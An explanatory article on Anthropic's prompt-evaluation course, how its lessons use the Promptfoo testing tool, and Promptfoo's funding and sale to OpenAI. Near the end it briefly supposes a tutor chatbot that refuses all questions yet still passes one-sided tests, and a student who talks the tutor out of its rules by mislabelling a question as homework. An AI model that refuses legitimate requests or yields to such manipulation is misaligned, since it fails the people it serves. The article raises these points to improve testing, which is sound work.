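# Promptfoo in Anthropic's prompt evaluation course

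## The course, the tool and the basics of testing a prompt

*Prompt evaluations* is a free course that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude language models, put on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2024. It teaches software developers how to test prompts, the written instructions that their programs send to a language model. Five of its nine lessons use Promptfoo, an open-source testing tool from a separate company. In March 2026 that company agreed to join OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors.

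### What a prompt evaluation is

A developer who changes a prompt wants to know whether the change helped. Reading two or three replies gives only a rough impression, since a model may handle one input well and the next one badly. A prompt evaluation, or eval, is a repeatable test that runs the prompt on a fixed set of inputs and scores the outputs. Anthropic has since summarized the idea as "give an AI an input, then apply grading logic to its output".

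Public benchmarks are another kind of evaluation. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), one of the best known, consists of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including abstract algebra and business ethics, according to EvalScope's *MMLU*. Because everyone who runs it uses the same questions, it can rank models against each other, but it doesn't measure whether a company's own prompt sorts its support tickets correctly. Claudepedia's *提示词评测方法论教程*, a Chinese adaptation of the course, starts lesson 1 by distinguishing benchmarks, which measure a model's general ability, from evals, which measure how it performs in the developer's particular use. An eval tests a prompt and a model together, so a developer can use it to compare prompts on one model or models on one prompt. A developer can also rerun an old eval after changing the program to catch anything that has stopped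 working.

The anatomy that the course uses goes back to a recipe that Alex Albert of Anthropic published in March 2024. Albert (2024), in *Building evals*, gives an eval four parts:

- the input, which the program usually inserts into a longer prompt template;
- the golden answer, the correct answer that someone has written down in advance;
- the output, which is whatever the model returns;
- the score.

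A test case is an input paired with its golden answer, which can be a literal string or a description of acceptable behavior. For a question about how many legs a human has, the golden answer is "2". For the request to send Jane an email about a meeting, Albert's golden answer is that the assistant should decline because it cannot send email, though it may offer a draft.

Where each case either passes or fails, the overall result is a fraction:

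accuracy = passed cases / all cases

Eight passes in twelve cases give 66.7%.

### Three kinds of grader

The grader decides whether an output passes. It can be code, a person or a second language model, and the choice largely determines what an eval costs to run. Albert reasons that writing questions and golden answers takes time but mostly happens once, while grading costs recur with every run, and developers run their evals often. The recipe therefore advises designing the test for cheap grading from the start, for instance by turning open questions into multiple choice.

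Grading with code is the cheapest method. Code can check almost instantly whether the output equals the golden answer or contains a key phrase, and it gives the same verdict every time. Albert considers it by far the best method when a task allows it. Many tasks do not, because good answers to an open question can differ in every word. Even on suitable tasks, code can reject a correct answer because of its formatting. In an example from Lesson 4 of the course, which appears in the Chinese translation *anthropics的prompt评测教程4*, a model had to sort customer complaints into categories. It named both correct categories for one complaint but failed because it put them on separate lines and the grading code expected a comma.

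Human graders can judge almost any task, but they take time and have to be paid, and Albert tells developers to avoid evals that need them where possible. Claudepedia limits human grading to small early trials and to setting a standard for calibrating the automatic methods.

The third option is to have a language model grade the outputs. The developer writes a grader prompt containing the output and a rubric (the criteria for a correct answer), and the grading model reasons about the case before returning "correct" or "incorrect". This method can score tone or free-form answers without paying people, but it requires another model call for every case. The grader can also be wrong, and its mistakes aren't visible in the final percentage. Albert says that Claude graded its own answers with a high level of accuracy, but the demonstration has only three answers, of which two passed. The recipe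 ends with more useful advice, which is to try a model grader on the task and read a sample of its verdicts before trusting it.

### The courses repository

*Prompt evaluations* is the fourth of five courses in one GitHub repository, a shared folder of files with a record of every change. Anthropic suggests taking them in order:

1. the basics of its API, the interface through which programs call Claude;
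2. an interactive tutorial on writing prompts;
3. prompting for realistic, complex tasks;
4. prompt evaluations;
5. tool use, which means letting Claude call outside functions.

The courses often use Claude 3 Haiku, at the time Anthropic's lowest-cost model, to keep students' API bills down. Much of the material is in Jupyter notebooks, documents that mix explanation with code the reader can run and edit. RepoMind's *anthropics / courses* lists 18,721 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) and 1,798 forks (copies made by other users) for the repository.

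The evaluation course is undated, but it seems not to have existed yet in late August 2024. The repository was public by 26 August, when the investment firm Linqto linked to it in the notes to a podcast episode, Anthropic News' *Anthropic Unveils Interactive Prompt Engineering Tutorial* (2024). Four days later, in *Anthropic's Prompt Engineering Interactive Tutorial* (2024), the software developer Simon Willison described using two commands to download it and run the notebooks. Both focused on the prompting tutorial. Maginative's *Anthropic Releases Two New Resources for Learning Prompt Engineering*, which reported on the two prompting courses when they were new, mentions only two others in the repository, on API fundamentals and tool use.

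Lesson 5 lists the Claude models that Promptfoo could then call, which gives a clue to the course's latest likely date. The newest model listed in the Chinese translation, *介绍 promptfoo*, is the Claude 3.5 Sonnet of 20 June 2024. The list does not include Anthropic's next version of that model, dated 22 October 2024. September or October 2024 is therefore the best guess for the course, although it rests on two absences and a list of this kind can be out of date.

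Colt Steele certainly maintained the course and very probably wrote much of it. A copy of the repository shows that Steele, using an Anthropic address, fixed a broken link in Anthropic's *Prompt evaluations*. Another of Steele's changes, which appears beside Anthropic's *Real world prompting*, renamed a folder to "prompt_evaluations" and updated the introduction. These records show only who saved each change, so other people at Anthropic may have drafted parts of the text.

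The nine lessons of Anthropic's *Prompt evaluations* cover, in order:

1. what an eval is and why a developer needs one;
2. grading outputs by hand in Anthropic's developer console;
3. a first, simple eval that a program scores;
4. a program-scored eval for a task of sorting texts into categories;
5. the first steps in Promptfoo;
6. the sorting task again, this time in Promptfoo;
7. adding a grader of one's own to Promptfoo;
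8. having a language model grade the outputs in Promptfoo;
9. tailoring that kind of model grader to the task.

Anthropic had already covered the subject in Albert's recipe and in a new section of its documentation, which Willison (2024) noted in *Claude* on 18 June. That section gave Python examples of several grading techniques, including using one model to judge another's output.

### Before Promptfoo: lessons 1 to 4

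Lesson 1 argues for using evals and describes the cycle that the other lessons repeat: write a prompt, collect the outputs, grade them, study the failures and revise the prompt.

In lesson 2 the reader goes through that cycle by hand in the Workbench, a page in Anthropic's developer console for writing and running prompts. The example prompt turns code from any programming language into Python. It has two blanks, one for the source code and one for the name of its language. The reader fills them in, looks at the reply, then switches to the Evaluate view, a table with one test case per row, and adds two more cases. The three cases are in JavaScript, Ruby and C#. The Chinese translation *anthropics的prompt评测教程2* follows the example screen by screen.

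The translations are good, but the outputs include unnecessary commentary. For a JavaScript snippet that needs one line of Python, the output also contains an introduction, three numbered remarks on Python conventions and an alternative version. This extra text is useless to an application that expects only code, so each output gets 3 out of 5. The reader then adds an instruction to put the translation inside a pair of tags and write nothing outside them. All three new outputs get 5 out of 5, and the Workbench can show the old and new versions side by side with their scores.

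The example demonstrates the method persuasively, but it is weak evidence about the prompt because the same three inputs exposed the fault and confirmed the repair, and the person grading the outputs knew what the repair was for. More rows would help, and Anthropic notes in its documentation that Claude can generate them in the Workbench, but somebody must still read every output. The lesson recommends more scalable methods for production.

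Lesson 3 replaces the reader's judgment with a short Python program. The exercise is to count an animal's legs from a one-sentence description, and the first three of its twelve test cases come from Albert's recipe. The program begins with a list of inputs and their golden answers. One function inserts an input into the prompt, and another sends the result to Claude 3 Haiku and returns the reply. The program collects a reply for every input, then compares each reply with its golden answer and prints the percentage that match exactly. It hardly changes from one version to the next, apart from the wording of the prompt and the test cases.

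The translation *anthropics的prompt评测教程3* reproduces the lesson, in which three successive prompts score 66.7%, 75% and 100%. The second prompt told the model to reply with only a digit, which fixed two replies that had been correct but wordy, but another case that had been correct came out wrong. This left a net gain of only one case out of twelve, or 8.3 percentage points. The lesson does warn readers not to rely on so small a dataset, but the percentage doesn't show that one case got worse, and a reader can find this only by comparing two long printouts entry by entry.

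The complaint-sorting exercise in lesson 4 has twenty cases, though Anthropic says it would normally want a hundred or so. It needs a longer program because a complaint can belong to two categories. *anthropics的prompt评测教程4* says that writing such logic from scratch is tedious and that the results are hard to compare side by side. Lesson 5 introduces a tool to handle both the logic and the comparison.

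### Promptfoo in 2024

Promptfoo automates the scoring loop. The developer lists prompts, models and test cases in a configuration file and runs a command. The program then calls the models, checks the outputs and shows the results in a table, with a column for each combination of prompt and model.

Ian Webster made the first commit, or saved change, to the code in April 2023 and published a first version that May, according to Repo Explainer's *Promptfoo*, a secondary source. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, Webster and Michael D'Angelo write that they founded Promptfoo in 2024. The two accounts are consistent if the founders mean the company, which Repo Explainer says Webster incorporated with D'Angelo around the middle of 2024, once the project had a following. If both are right, the software was about a year and a half old at the time of Anthropic's course, and the company was only a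 few months old.

The tool's code is under the MIT license, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, even commercially, as long as they keep the license notice. Students therefore pay for calls to Claude but not for the tool.

Promptfoo also runs from the command line on the user's own machine and keeps its results there. Prompts and data stay on the machine only if the model runs there too, although Repo Explainer says they never leave it. In Anthropic's lessons, promptfoo sends every prompt to Anthropic's servers, as the hand-written program did.

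## How the lessons teach evaluation with Promptfoo

### Counting legs again

Lesson 5 reuses the leg-counting exercise from lesson 3, with the same twelve statements and golden answers, so Promptfoo is the only new thing to learn. Running `npx promptfoo@latest init` in a terminal creates a configuration file named promptfooconfig.yaml. The reader replaces its contents with a list of prompts, a list of providers (Promptfoo's word for the models under test, or the services that offer them) and the name of a test file. By the end of the lesson, as *介绍 promptfoo* shows, the file contains the following lines. The comments after the # signs are explanatory additions.

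```yaml
prompts:
  - prompts.py:simple_prompt            # asks for a number
  - prompts.py:better_prompt            # asks for a single digit
  - prompts.py:chain_of_thought_prompt  # asks for reasoning first
providers:
  - anthropic:messages:claude-3-haiku-20240307     # cheaper model
  - anthropic:messages:claude-3-5-sonnet-20240620  # stronger model
tests: animal_legs_tests.csv            # inputs and golden answers
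defaultTest:
  options:
    transform: file://transform.py      # clean-up before grading
```

Each entry under `prompts` points to a short Python function that inserts an animal statement into one wording of the prompt. The tests are in a CSV file, a plain-text table with commas between the columns:

```
animal_statement,__expected
"The animal is a snake.","0"
"The animal is an octopus.","8"
"The animal is a cat with two extra legs.","6"
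```

The first column holds the input, and the second, whose name starts with two underscores, is Promptfoo's notation for the golden answer. If the second column contains a bare value, Promptfoo checks for an exact match, which its *Deterministic metrics* lists as `equals`. The command `npx promptfoo@latest eval` runs every prompt on every statement and grades the replies, and `npx promptfoo@latest view` opens the results in a browser.

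The first run uses only Claude 3 Haiku and the first two prompts. The simple prompt fails all twelve cases and scores 0%. Clicking on one of the failures shows that Haiku gave the correct answer, 0, but added an explanation, so the full reply did not equal the golden answer. Either the reply or the grader could be at fault, depending on the application. A program that expects a bare number would break on the explanation, while a person would be satisfied with it. In either case, the 0% score doesn't show how many of the twelve answers were right.

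The score is also odd because the same wording scored 66.7% in lesson 3, on the same model and cases. If each reply still had a two-in-three chance of passing, all twelve would fail only about once in half a million runs, so something in the request had probably changed. Promptfoo may have sent different settings from the hand-written program, such as how randomly the model picks its words, but the lesson doesn't explain the difference.

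The second prompt instructs the model to answer with "a single digit like 2 or 9". It passes most cases but fails some that take more reasoning, such as the fox that loses a leg and grows back two. A model that follows the instruction can't pass the case of a spider with two extra legs, because the golden answer is 10.

The third prompt uses chain of thought, so the model reasons step by step before it answers. Haiku scores 100% with it. Because a reply that includes reasoning can't equal an expected answer such as "10", the prompt tells the model to put its final answer between answer tags, and the `transform` line in the configuration file names a script that processes each output before Promptfoo grades it. In the hand-written version, which *anthropics的prompt评测教程3* reproduces, a search pattern extracts the text between the tags. Promptfoo's script has to do the same, and it evidently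 leaves replies without tags unchanged, because plain replies also passed while it was switched on.

Adding Claude 3.5 Sonnet takes one more line under `providers`. The number of requests grows by multiplication:

3 prompts × 2 models × 12 cases = 72 requests

Sonnet scores 100% even with the simple prompt, on which Haiku scored 0%. A developer could therefore pay for Sonnet, or keep the cheaper Haiku and pay for longer replies. Anthropic presents finding the best combination of prompt and model as a main benefit of Promptfoo.

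With the reasoning prompt, however, Sonnet misses one case and scores 11 out of 12, or 91.7%. For the statement "The animal is an octopus", the golden answer is 8, but Sonnet reasoned that an octopus has arms and no legs. Haiku had passed this case in lesson 3 with less accurate zoology, reasoning that an octopus has eight tentacles, which people often call legs. Anthropic jokes that Sonnet was too clever and suggests that the prompt should define a leg. A developer could equally decide that the golden answer is wrong.

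### Complaints with two correct labels

Lesson 6 moves the complaint-sorting exercise from lesson 4 into Promptfoo, again with Claude 3 Haiku. The five categories are software bug, hardware malfunction, user error, feature request and service outage. Five of the twenty complaints have two correct labels. For example, one customer writes that the app is crashing and the phone is overheating, which is both a software bug and a hardware malfunction.

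An exact match would fail a reply that gave the two labels in the opposite order, so *anthropics的prompt评测教程6* uses `contains-all`, one of Promptfoo's ready-made assertions (checks that an output must pass). The expected value for the overheating phone is `contains-all:Software Bug,Hardware Malfunction`, and a reply passes if both labels appear anywhere in it.

The hand-written grader in lesson 4 was stricter than `contains-all`. It split the reply at the commas and required the resulting set of labels to equal the golden set, in any order, so it rejected replies with a missing or extra label. `contains-all` accepts the pair of labels on separate lines, which the comma rule had rejected, but it also ignores extra labels, so a model that answered every complaint with all five categories would score 100%.

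The basic prompt scored 85% in lesson 4 and 80% in lesson 6, even though lesson 6 uses a more lenient grader. That grader, `contains-all`, would have passed 18 of the 20 replies printed in *anthropics的prompt评测教程4*, or 90%. A change in the prompt may partly explain the lower score. Lesson 6 presents the prompt as the same one, but its last instruction asks for "the classification", where the earlier version asked for the matching "category or categories". The singular could have encouraged Haiku to stop at one label. The difference could also come from ordinary variation between runs, and one run of each version isn't enough to separate the two causes.

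The improved prompt scores 100% in both lessons. It defines the categories and gives nine labeled sample complaints, some of which closely resemble the test cases. In one sample, a customer says it would be great if "your app had a dark mode", and in a test case a customer says the same about "a dark mode option". Another sample, about software that makes a computer "super laggy", is labeled as a software bug. In lesson 4, the basic prompt had failed on a complaint about an app that slows down a phone, so this sample nearly gives Haiku the answer. The perfect score therefore partly reflects Haiku's ability to copy labels from the prompt. A larger dataset would help only if the new rows were kept separate from the samples in the prompt.

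### A grader written in Python

Some pass rules don't fit any ready-made assertion. In lesson 7, the prompt asks for a short paragraph that mentions a given topic an exact number of times, and the reader writes the grader as a Python function called `get_assert`. An assertion of type `python` in the configuration file points Promptfoo to that function.

Promptfoo calls this function for every output and gives it the output text and the test case details, including the topic and the required count. The function counts the mentions of the topic and passes the output only if that number matches the required count. A custom grader can return true or false, a score, or a result with a verdict, a score and a written reason, as the sample file *assert.py* shows.

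Claudepedia reports that Claude 3 Haiku passed about 20% of the cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed all of them. These figures are somewhat uncertain because Claudepedia retells the course loosely and lists only four test cases, which can't produce a score of 20%. Its code also shows how easily a grader can miss part of a prompt. The prompt requires lower-case letters only, but the grading function ignores capitals when it counts, so a paragraph full of capitals could pass.

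### Grading with a second model

Lesson 8 evaluates a tutor chatbot for middle-school children that should answer questions about schoolwork and turn away everything else. Because refusals can take many forms, *anthropics的prompt评测教程8* describes searching for set phrases such as "I'm sorry" as too fragile. The reader instead uses Promptfoo's ready-made model grader, `llm-rubric`, to check whether the reply refuses to answer and redirects the child to academic topics. Claude 3.5 Sonnet plays the tutor, and Claude 3 Opus grades its replies.

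The five test questions include how to persuade one's parents to allow a later bedtime and which free mobile game is best. With the first prompt, Sonnet declines to answer most of them but does list famous left-footed soccer players. A second prompt names the permitted subjects and does better, but most of the refusals begin with an apology. The reader then adds a third prompt that forbids apologizing, along with a second criterion, "Is not apologetic". An output must satisfy both criteria to pass.

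This small eval has become fairly expensive. Three prompts and five questions produce 15 replies, and grading each reply on two criteria takes 30 calls, twice as many as the tutoring. Not all of these verdicts need a model. In the failure that the lesson examines, Opus flagged the reply for beginning with "I'm sorry", which a simple text search would have found for free.

A more serious weakness is that all five questions are off-topic. A tutor that refused to discuss anything, even fractions, could get a perfect score. Claudepedia's version avoids this by adding questions about photosynthesis and the French Revolution that the tutor should answer. Anthropic's 2026 guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends testing both cases where a behavior should occur and cases where it shouldn't, because "one-sided evals create one-sided optimization".

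Lesson 9 combines the custom function of lesson 7 with the model grader of lesson 8. Three prompts ask Claude 3.5 Sonnet to summarize eight long Wikipedia articles for grade-school children, which makes 24 summaries. For each one, `get_assert` sends the article and the summary to a grading model with a long rubric and two graded examples. The grader returns three scores from 1 to 5 and an explanation, and the function averages the scores:

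score = (conciseness + accuracy + tone) / 3

A summary passes if its average score is 4.5 or above. If the grader gives only whole numbers, a passing summary can lose at most one of the 15 points. A point lost for a factual error lowers the average as much as a point lost for a difficult word, which a developer may not want.

The rubric in *anthropics的prompt评测教程9* also contains a mistake that could change the results. It defines scores of 1, 3 and 5 for conciseness and accuracy, but only 1, 2 and 3 for tone, where a 3 means the summary is consistently simple, clear and engaging. A grader that followed this wording would give an ideal summary 5, 5 and 3, and the summary would fail with an average of 4.33. One of the graded examples receives a 5 for tone, which conflicts with this scale.

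In this lesson, Sonnet also grades the summaries it writes. If it misinterprets a passage when summarizing an article, it may do so again when checking the summary.

### What the course leaves out

Lessons 8 and 9 do not have the reader check the grader against human judgment. Lesson 8 looks at a couple of Opus's verdicts, which is a good habit but does not measure how often Opus is wrong. That would require people to grade a sample of the same outputs and compare their verdicts with the model's. Anthropic recommends doing this often when the task is subjective, and gives the example of Descript, a video-editing company whose product team wrote the criteria for its model graders and periodically recalibrates them against human judgment. The 2026 guide also recommends keeping a reference solution for each task, which is a known good output that passes every grader. Grading one excellent summary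 several times might have exposed the faulty tone scale.

The octopus would not meet the guide's standard for a test case, which is that two experts working separately should reach the same verdict. Anthropic doesn't want developers to avoid unclear inputs altogether, though. The edge cases to consider in its *Define success criteria and build evaluations* include ones on which even people would struggle to agree. A strict golden answer is a poor way to grade such cases.

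Another omission is repetition. The lessons draw their conclusions from a single run of each version, although the unexplained differences between lessons 3 and 5 and between lessons 4 and 6 show how far a score can move. In the 2026 guide each attempt at a task is a trial, and Anthropic runs several because outputs vary. It describes two ways of summarizing them. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, and the second, pass^k, is the chance that all of them do. If p is the chance of success in one trial and the trials are independent:

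pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

With a success rate of p = 0.75 per trial, pass@3 is about 98% and pass^3 is about 42%. Pass@3 suits a tool that can make several attempts and keep the best one, while pass^3 suits something like the school tutor, which has to respond appropriately every time a child uses it.

The newer guide also differs from the lessons on extreme scores. Anthropic now treats a 0% pass rate over many trials of a strong model as most often a sign of a broken task. The first result in lesson 5 fits that explanation well, even though it came from a single run of a small model, because the prompt didn't say that the reply must contain only the number. Several exercises stop when a prompt reaches 100%. An eval with that score can't measure further improvement, so Anthropic suggests keeping it to catch regressions and writing harder cases to guide further work.

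The 2026 advice is more relaxed than the course about the number of test cases. Anthropic considers 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures a great start, because early changes to a system tend to have large effects. A developer who put off testing because they didn't have a hundred cases could start with fewer.

The largest gap in the course is agents, systems in which a model uses tools over many steps. Every grader in the course evaluates one reply to one prompt. A grader that checks only an agent's reply would pass one confirming a flight booking even if the airline's database had no reservation. Anthropic's guide therefore distinguishes the transcript, the full record of what the agent did, from the outcome, the resulting state of the environment. Promptfoo has since added assertions that can check whether an agent used a particular tool, called its tools in the right order or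 achieved the user's goal.

The course doesn't teach red teaming either, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others do. The children in lesson 8's five test cases ask about games and sleepovers, but none tries to talk the tutor out of its rules. A tutor could pass all five and still give in to a student who claimed that the soccer question was history homework.

All the models in the exercises are long out of date; Anthropic's 2026 guide takes an example from Claude Opus 4.5. The tool has changed too, because the `@latest` in each command fetches the newest version of Promptfoo. Readers who follow the lessons today should put current model names in the configuration file and expect different scores. A newer model may well pass the leg-counting test with the simplest prompt, as Sonnet did in 2024, and the exercise would then need harder questions.

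## Why Anthropic taught with an outside tool, and what Promptfoo gained

### The reasons in lesson 5

Anthropic gives practical reasons for using Promptfoo at the start of lesson 5, *介绍 promptfoo*. It says that writing an eval from scratch can work well but is a little tedious, and that a purpose-built tool is usually more practical. Many such tools exist, and new ones keep coming out. Anthropic introduces Promptfoo as one that is open source and easy to use. It includes batch testing, version control and performance analysis, so developers can work on their prompts instead of maintaining a test framework. It also makes it easy to run the same eval across several prompts, models and providers.

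The complaint about tedium is fair. The hand-written program in *anthropics的prompt评测教程3* is short, but the reader has to repeat much of it for every new prompt.

Semgrep, a company that makes code-scanning software, had already come to the same view. *Does your LLM thing work?* (2024) describes how Semgrep's AI team tested an assistant that ran on 14 separate chains of prompts. The team began with its own scripts but didn't want to build screens for comparing responses or write connecting code for every new model provider. It ruled out tools without public source code and chose Promptfoo because it had the healthiest community among the few projects designed mainly for scoring evals. When the article appeared on 6 September 2024, Semgrep had been using its system for at least half a year, so Anthropic's course can't have influenced the choice.

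Semgrep still had to write a wrapper script, called Eevee, because the team found it hard to keep the prompts and test data in Promptfoo in sync with those in the real application. Before each run, Eevee fetches the current prompt templates and gathers test cases from a staging database or from stored samples of production data. Anthropic's students don't have this problem because their prompts exist only in the exercises. A team with a live product probably would, and Promptfoo would then save it less work than lesson 5 suggests.

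Simon Willison had been looking for a good eval tool for a while before trying Promptfoo in April 2025. Willison (2025), in *Exploring Promptfoo via Dave Guarino’s SNAP evals*, ran a set of tests that Guarino had written about eligibility for food stamps in the United States. The run took a few minutes and ended with 78 successes, 47 failures and 50 errors. The errors were Willison's own mistake, a key for Google's models saved under the wrong name, but Promptfoo included them in the pass rate:

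78 / (78 + 47 + 50) = 44.6%

Without the errors, it would have been 78 out of 125, or 62.4%. A beginner who looked only at the percentage could blame the models for a mistake in the setup. Willison still had "excellent first impressions" and thought Promptfoo might be the most mature open-source option at the time, though he had only tried it briefly with someone else's tests.

Other developers disliked the way Promptfoo works. Its configuration file is in YAML, a plain-text format for settings. In an online discussion, one developer complained about having to learn Promptfoo's own syntax, which allows pieces of code inside a list, and said they had seen similar tools lose out to ordinary programming in other fields. Another chose Promptfoo for a web application because the alternatives were written in Python, too mathematical or available only as hosted services, but still found it awkward.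 Anthropic's lessons avoid some of these problems by keeping the prompts in Python files and, from lesson 7, using custom graders written in Python.

### Reasons that can only be inferred

Anthropic seems never to have given a strategic reason for choosing an outside tool. Of several plausible reasons, the best supported is a gap in its own product. Anthropic's *Evaluate prompts in the developer console* (2024) announced the Workbench's testing features on 9 July 2024. Developers could import test cases from a CSV file and run them all with one click, but the only scoring Anthropic mentioned was the 5-point scale that the reader applies by hand in lesson 2. In *anthropics的prompt评测教程2*, Anthropic recommends the Workbench as a starting point before stricter evals graded by code or by a model. A course on automatic grading therefore needed another tool.

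This explanation would be less likely if the Workbench could already grade automatically in autumn 2024. Even if it is right, it explains only why Anthropic used something other than the Workbench. Anthropic could have continued with plain Python, as in lessons 3 and 4, or picked one of Promptfoo's rivals.

Cost is another likely consideration, since a free tool fits Anthropic's aim of keeping students' bills down. But Promptfoo wasn't the only free option, and it is written in TypeScript, a language related to JavaScript, while the course's code is in Python. DEV.co, a software agency, lists DeepEval as a Python-first alternative and considers it the better choice for Python teams, although it says DeepEval has a smaller community. If Anthropic had considered only cost and convenience for Python programmers, DeepEval would have been a strong candidate.

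Anthropic could also have had a commercial motive, though the lessons offer little evidence of one. Promptfoo can show a Claude model beside an OpenAI model, which helps a company that expects its models to compare well. But every model in the exercises is Anthropic's, and if Anthropic had wanted to win over its rivals' customers, it would probably have included a rival's model in at least one exercise. Lesson 5 does give readers a reason to pay more for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but a hand-written program could have done the same. A test suite that works with any provider also makes it easier for customers to leave Anthropic.

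Anthropic's course writers may have chosen Promptfoo because they knew it before they started preparing the lessons. When Promptfoo announced its first funding round, before the course existed, it named Anthropic among the companies whose engineers were using its software. In *介绍 promptfoo*, Anthropic writes that "we" tend to keep all related prompts in one Python file, which sounds like a habit formed in earlier work, though it could be one instructor's way of teaching.

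Promptfoo's *Press Center* suggests a closer relationship, describing teaching materials from Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and IBM as "developed in partnership with industry leaders". The phrase covers all four organizations and gives no terms, so it could mean anything from a contract to a few emails. Anthropic mentions no partner in its introduction to the course or in lesson 5. A contract or payment would change this account considerably, but there is no public sign of either.

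### How a lesson became an endorsement

On the same press page, Promptfoo quotes Anthropic as calling it "a streamlined, out-of-the-box solution" that can greatly reduce the time and effort of thorough prompt testing. The quotation almost certainly comes from lesson 5, because the Chinese translation has a sentence that makes the same points in the same order. It lacks only the word "streamlined", which a translator could easily have dropped.

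The words are therefore probably genuine, but they sound stronger when quoted alone. In the lesson they follow a remark that many tools are available, and a few lines later Anthropic praises "Promptfoo and other evaluation tools" as a great improvement on hand-written code. Promptfoo makes a stronger claim when it introduces the four sets of materials, presenting them as recognition that it is "an essential tool" for developing, evaluating and securing applications. Anthropic's course doesn't cover security, and lesson 5 doesn't describe Promptfoo as essential.

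Praise in Anthropic's teaching materials was valuable to Promptfoo. In August 2024, Willison rated Anthropic's documentation the best of any leading language-model vendor. Suphi Cankurt's *Promptfoo* (2026), a profile on the security tools site AppSec Santa, was still repeating the praise in November 2026, about two years after the course came out.

Anthropic taught with Promptfoo and recommended it, though only as a good option for people learning to write evals. It is less clear whether Anthropic used Promptfoo for its own work, and the early evidence came from Promptfoo itself. In its 2024 funding announcement, Promptfoo counted engineers "at companies like Shopify, Amazon, and Anthropic", which could be true if only one Anthropic engineer had installed the program. A year later, Webster and D'Angelo wrote in *Promptfoo Raises $18.4M Series A to Build the Definitive AI Security Stack*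 that foundation model labs, the companies that build large general-purpose models, tested their models with Promptfoo before release, but they didn't name the labs.

By April 2026 the description on Promptfoo's GitHub page ended with "Used by OpenAI and Anthropic". That line is missing from a copy of the description that Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, took in roughly the second half of 2025, so Promptfoo probably added it long after the course appeared. Other pages, including dsebastien.net's *Promptfoo*, have since repeated the claim as fact. Anthropic said in 2026 that it used the tool, but the course alone would not have proved this, because a company can teach with a program that its own engineers don't use.

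### Money, users and stars

Promptfoo raised two rounds of funding, and the course could have influenced only the second. Andreessen Horowitz led the first, a $5 million round that Sacra, which tracks private companies, dates to July 2024. The evaluation course most likely came out two or three months later. Insight Partners led the second round, of $18.4 million, in July 2025, bringing the total to $23.4 million, according to SecurityWeek's *Promptfoo Raises $18.4 Million for AI Security Platform*. Sacra estimates that the company was then worth about $85.5 million.

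The founders didn't mention Anthropic's course when they announced the second round. They wrote almost entirely about security, and Promptfoo had been moving toward security before the course existed. In its July 2024 announcement, Promptfoo was already writing about vulnerabilities and promised an "AI red team for everyone else", meaning developers without the specialist teams of the big AI companies. Promptfoo's *11 posts tagged with "company-update"* include later announcements of a security certification, a scanner for application code and a scanner for model files. Anthropic was teaching people to use Promptfoo for testing while Promptfoo built its business mainly on security.

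Published user counts conflict, partly because old numbers stayed in circulation. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*, a report on the sale to OpenAI in March 2026, gave figures that match Promptfoo's own from eight months earlier. New numbers sometimes differed too. For the 2025 funding round, Insight Partners' *Promptfoo Raises $18.4 Million Series A to Build Definitive AI Security Stack* (2025) gave a lower count of developers than the founders did, closer to the milestone that D'Angelo (2025) had announced in June in *Celebrating 100,000 Users*.

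| Date | Users or developers | Fortune 500 companies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | over 25,000 | no figure | Promptfoo |
| June 2025 | over 100,000 | "dozens" | D'Angelo |
| July 2025 | over 100,000 | more than 30 | Insight Partners |
| July 2025 | over 125,000 | "more than 30" and "40+" | Webster and D'Angelo |
| February 2026 | over 200,000 | no figure | Promptfoo |
| March 2026 | over 350,000, with 130,000 active each month | more than 25% (over 125) | Webster and D'Angelo |
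| March 2026 | over 125,000 | more than 30 | The Next Web |

All these numbers seem to come from Promptfoo, and they don't all measure the same thing. The 350,000 figure from March 2026 includes every developer who had ever used the tool, so it can't fall when people stop using it. The 130,000 active each month are a better guide to how widely it is used.

The user counts contain no obvious jump after the course. Between July 2024 and June 2025, the period in which the course appeared, the number of users grew fourfold, or roughly 13% a month. Over the next nine months it grew to three and a half times its size, or roughly 15% a month. The absolute gains differ much more, at about 75,000 new users in the first period and 250,000 in the second. A modest effect could easily be missed with only two intervals between rounded numbers, but a large one should have made growth in the first period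 stand out.

GitHub stars support the same conclusion. Promptfoo had 8,269 when Ecosyste.ms took its copy in 2025, and Cankurt gives 26,890 for November 2026. More than two thirds of the stars therefore came at least several months after the course, in a period that includes the sale. Stars are a loose measure of use, since people can bookmark a project after reading a news story and never install it.

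Downloads are closer to actual use. In November 2024, Pkg Stats showed 66,633 downloads from npm, the service that distributes the program, but didn't state the period they covered. If it was a month, monthly downloads had grown to about two and a half times that number by the second half of 2025, when Ecosyste.ms recorded 163,514 in a month. Students following the lessons would add to these totals, but so would companies whose automated tests reinstall the program many times a day.

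No study isolates the effect of Anthropic's course. Weekly download figures from before and after its release, or a survey asking new users where they had heard of Promptfoo, would help to measure it. D'Angelo gives the course some credit, attributing Promptfoo's growth to an active open-source community, regular releases and "educational collaborations with leading AI organizations", which included Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and IBM. D'Angelo also wrote that these collaborations had helped to educate "thousands of developers". If that means fewer than 10,000, they reached less than a tenth of the users Promptfoo had by then, and only some of those developers were Anthropic's students. The course could still have helped indirectly, by reassuring companies that had heard of Promptfoo elsewhere.

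## OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo and what Anthropic did next

### Anthropic's January recommendation

Anthropic was still recommending Promptfoo at the start of 2026. On 9 January, it published *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, with an appendix of frameworks for teams that didn't want to build their own test infrastructure. A copy stored on 16 March lists five: Harbor, Promptfoo, Braintrust, Langfuse and LangSmith. In that copy, Promptfoo is the only one Anthropic says it uses itself, for "business assessments".

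The copy is a paraphrase, so the exact wording is uncertain. For example, it has "an excellent beginning" where Anthropic wrote "a great start", and "business assessments" is probably a rewording of something like "product evals". The copy is still the best evidence that Anthropic used Promptfoo in its own work, although it doesn't show how heavily or for which products.

### The deal and the promises

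On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying Promptfoo and planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for businesses that create and run AI agents. Frontier would test those agents for weaknesses such as data leaks, misuse of tools and prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. It would also keep records of the tests for compliance staff. OpenAI mentioned evaluation too, but most of the plan concerned security.

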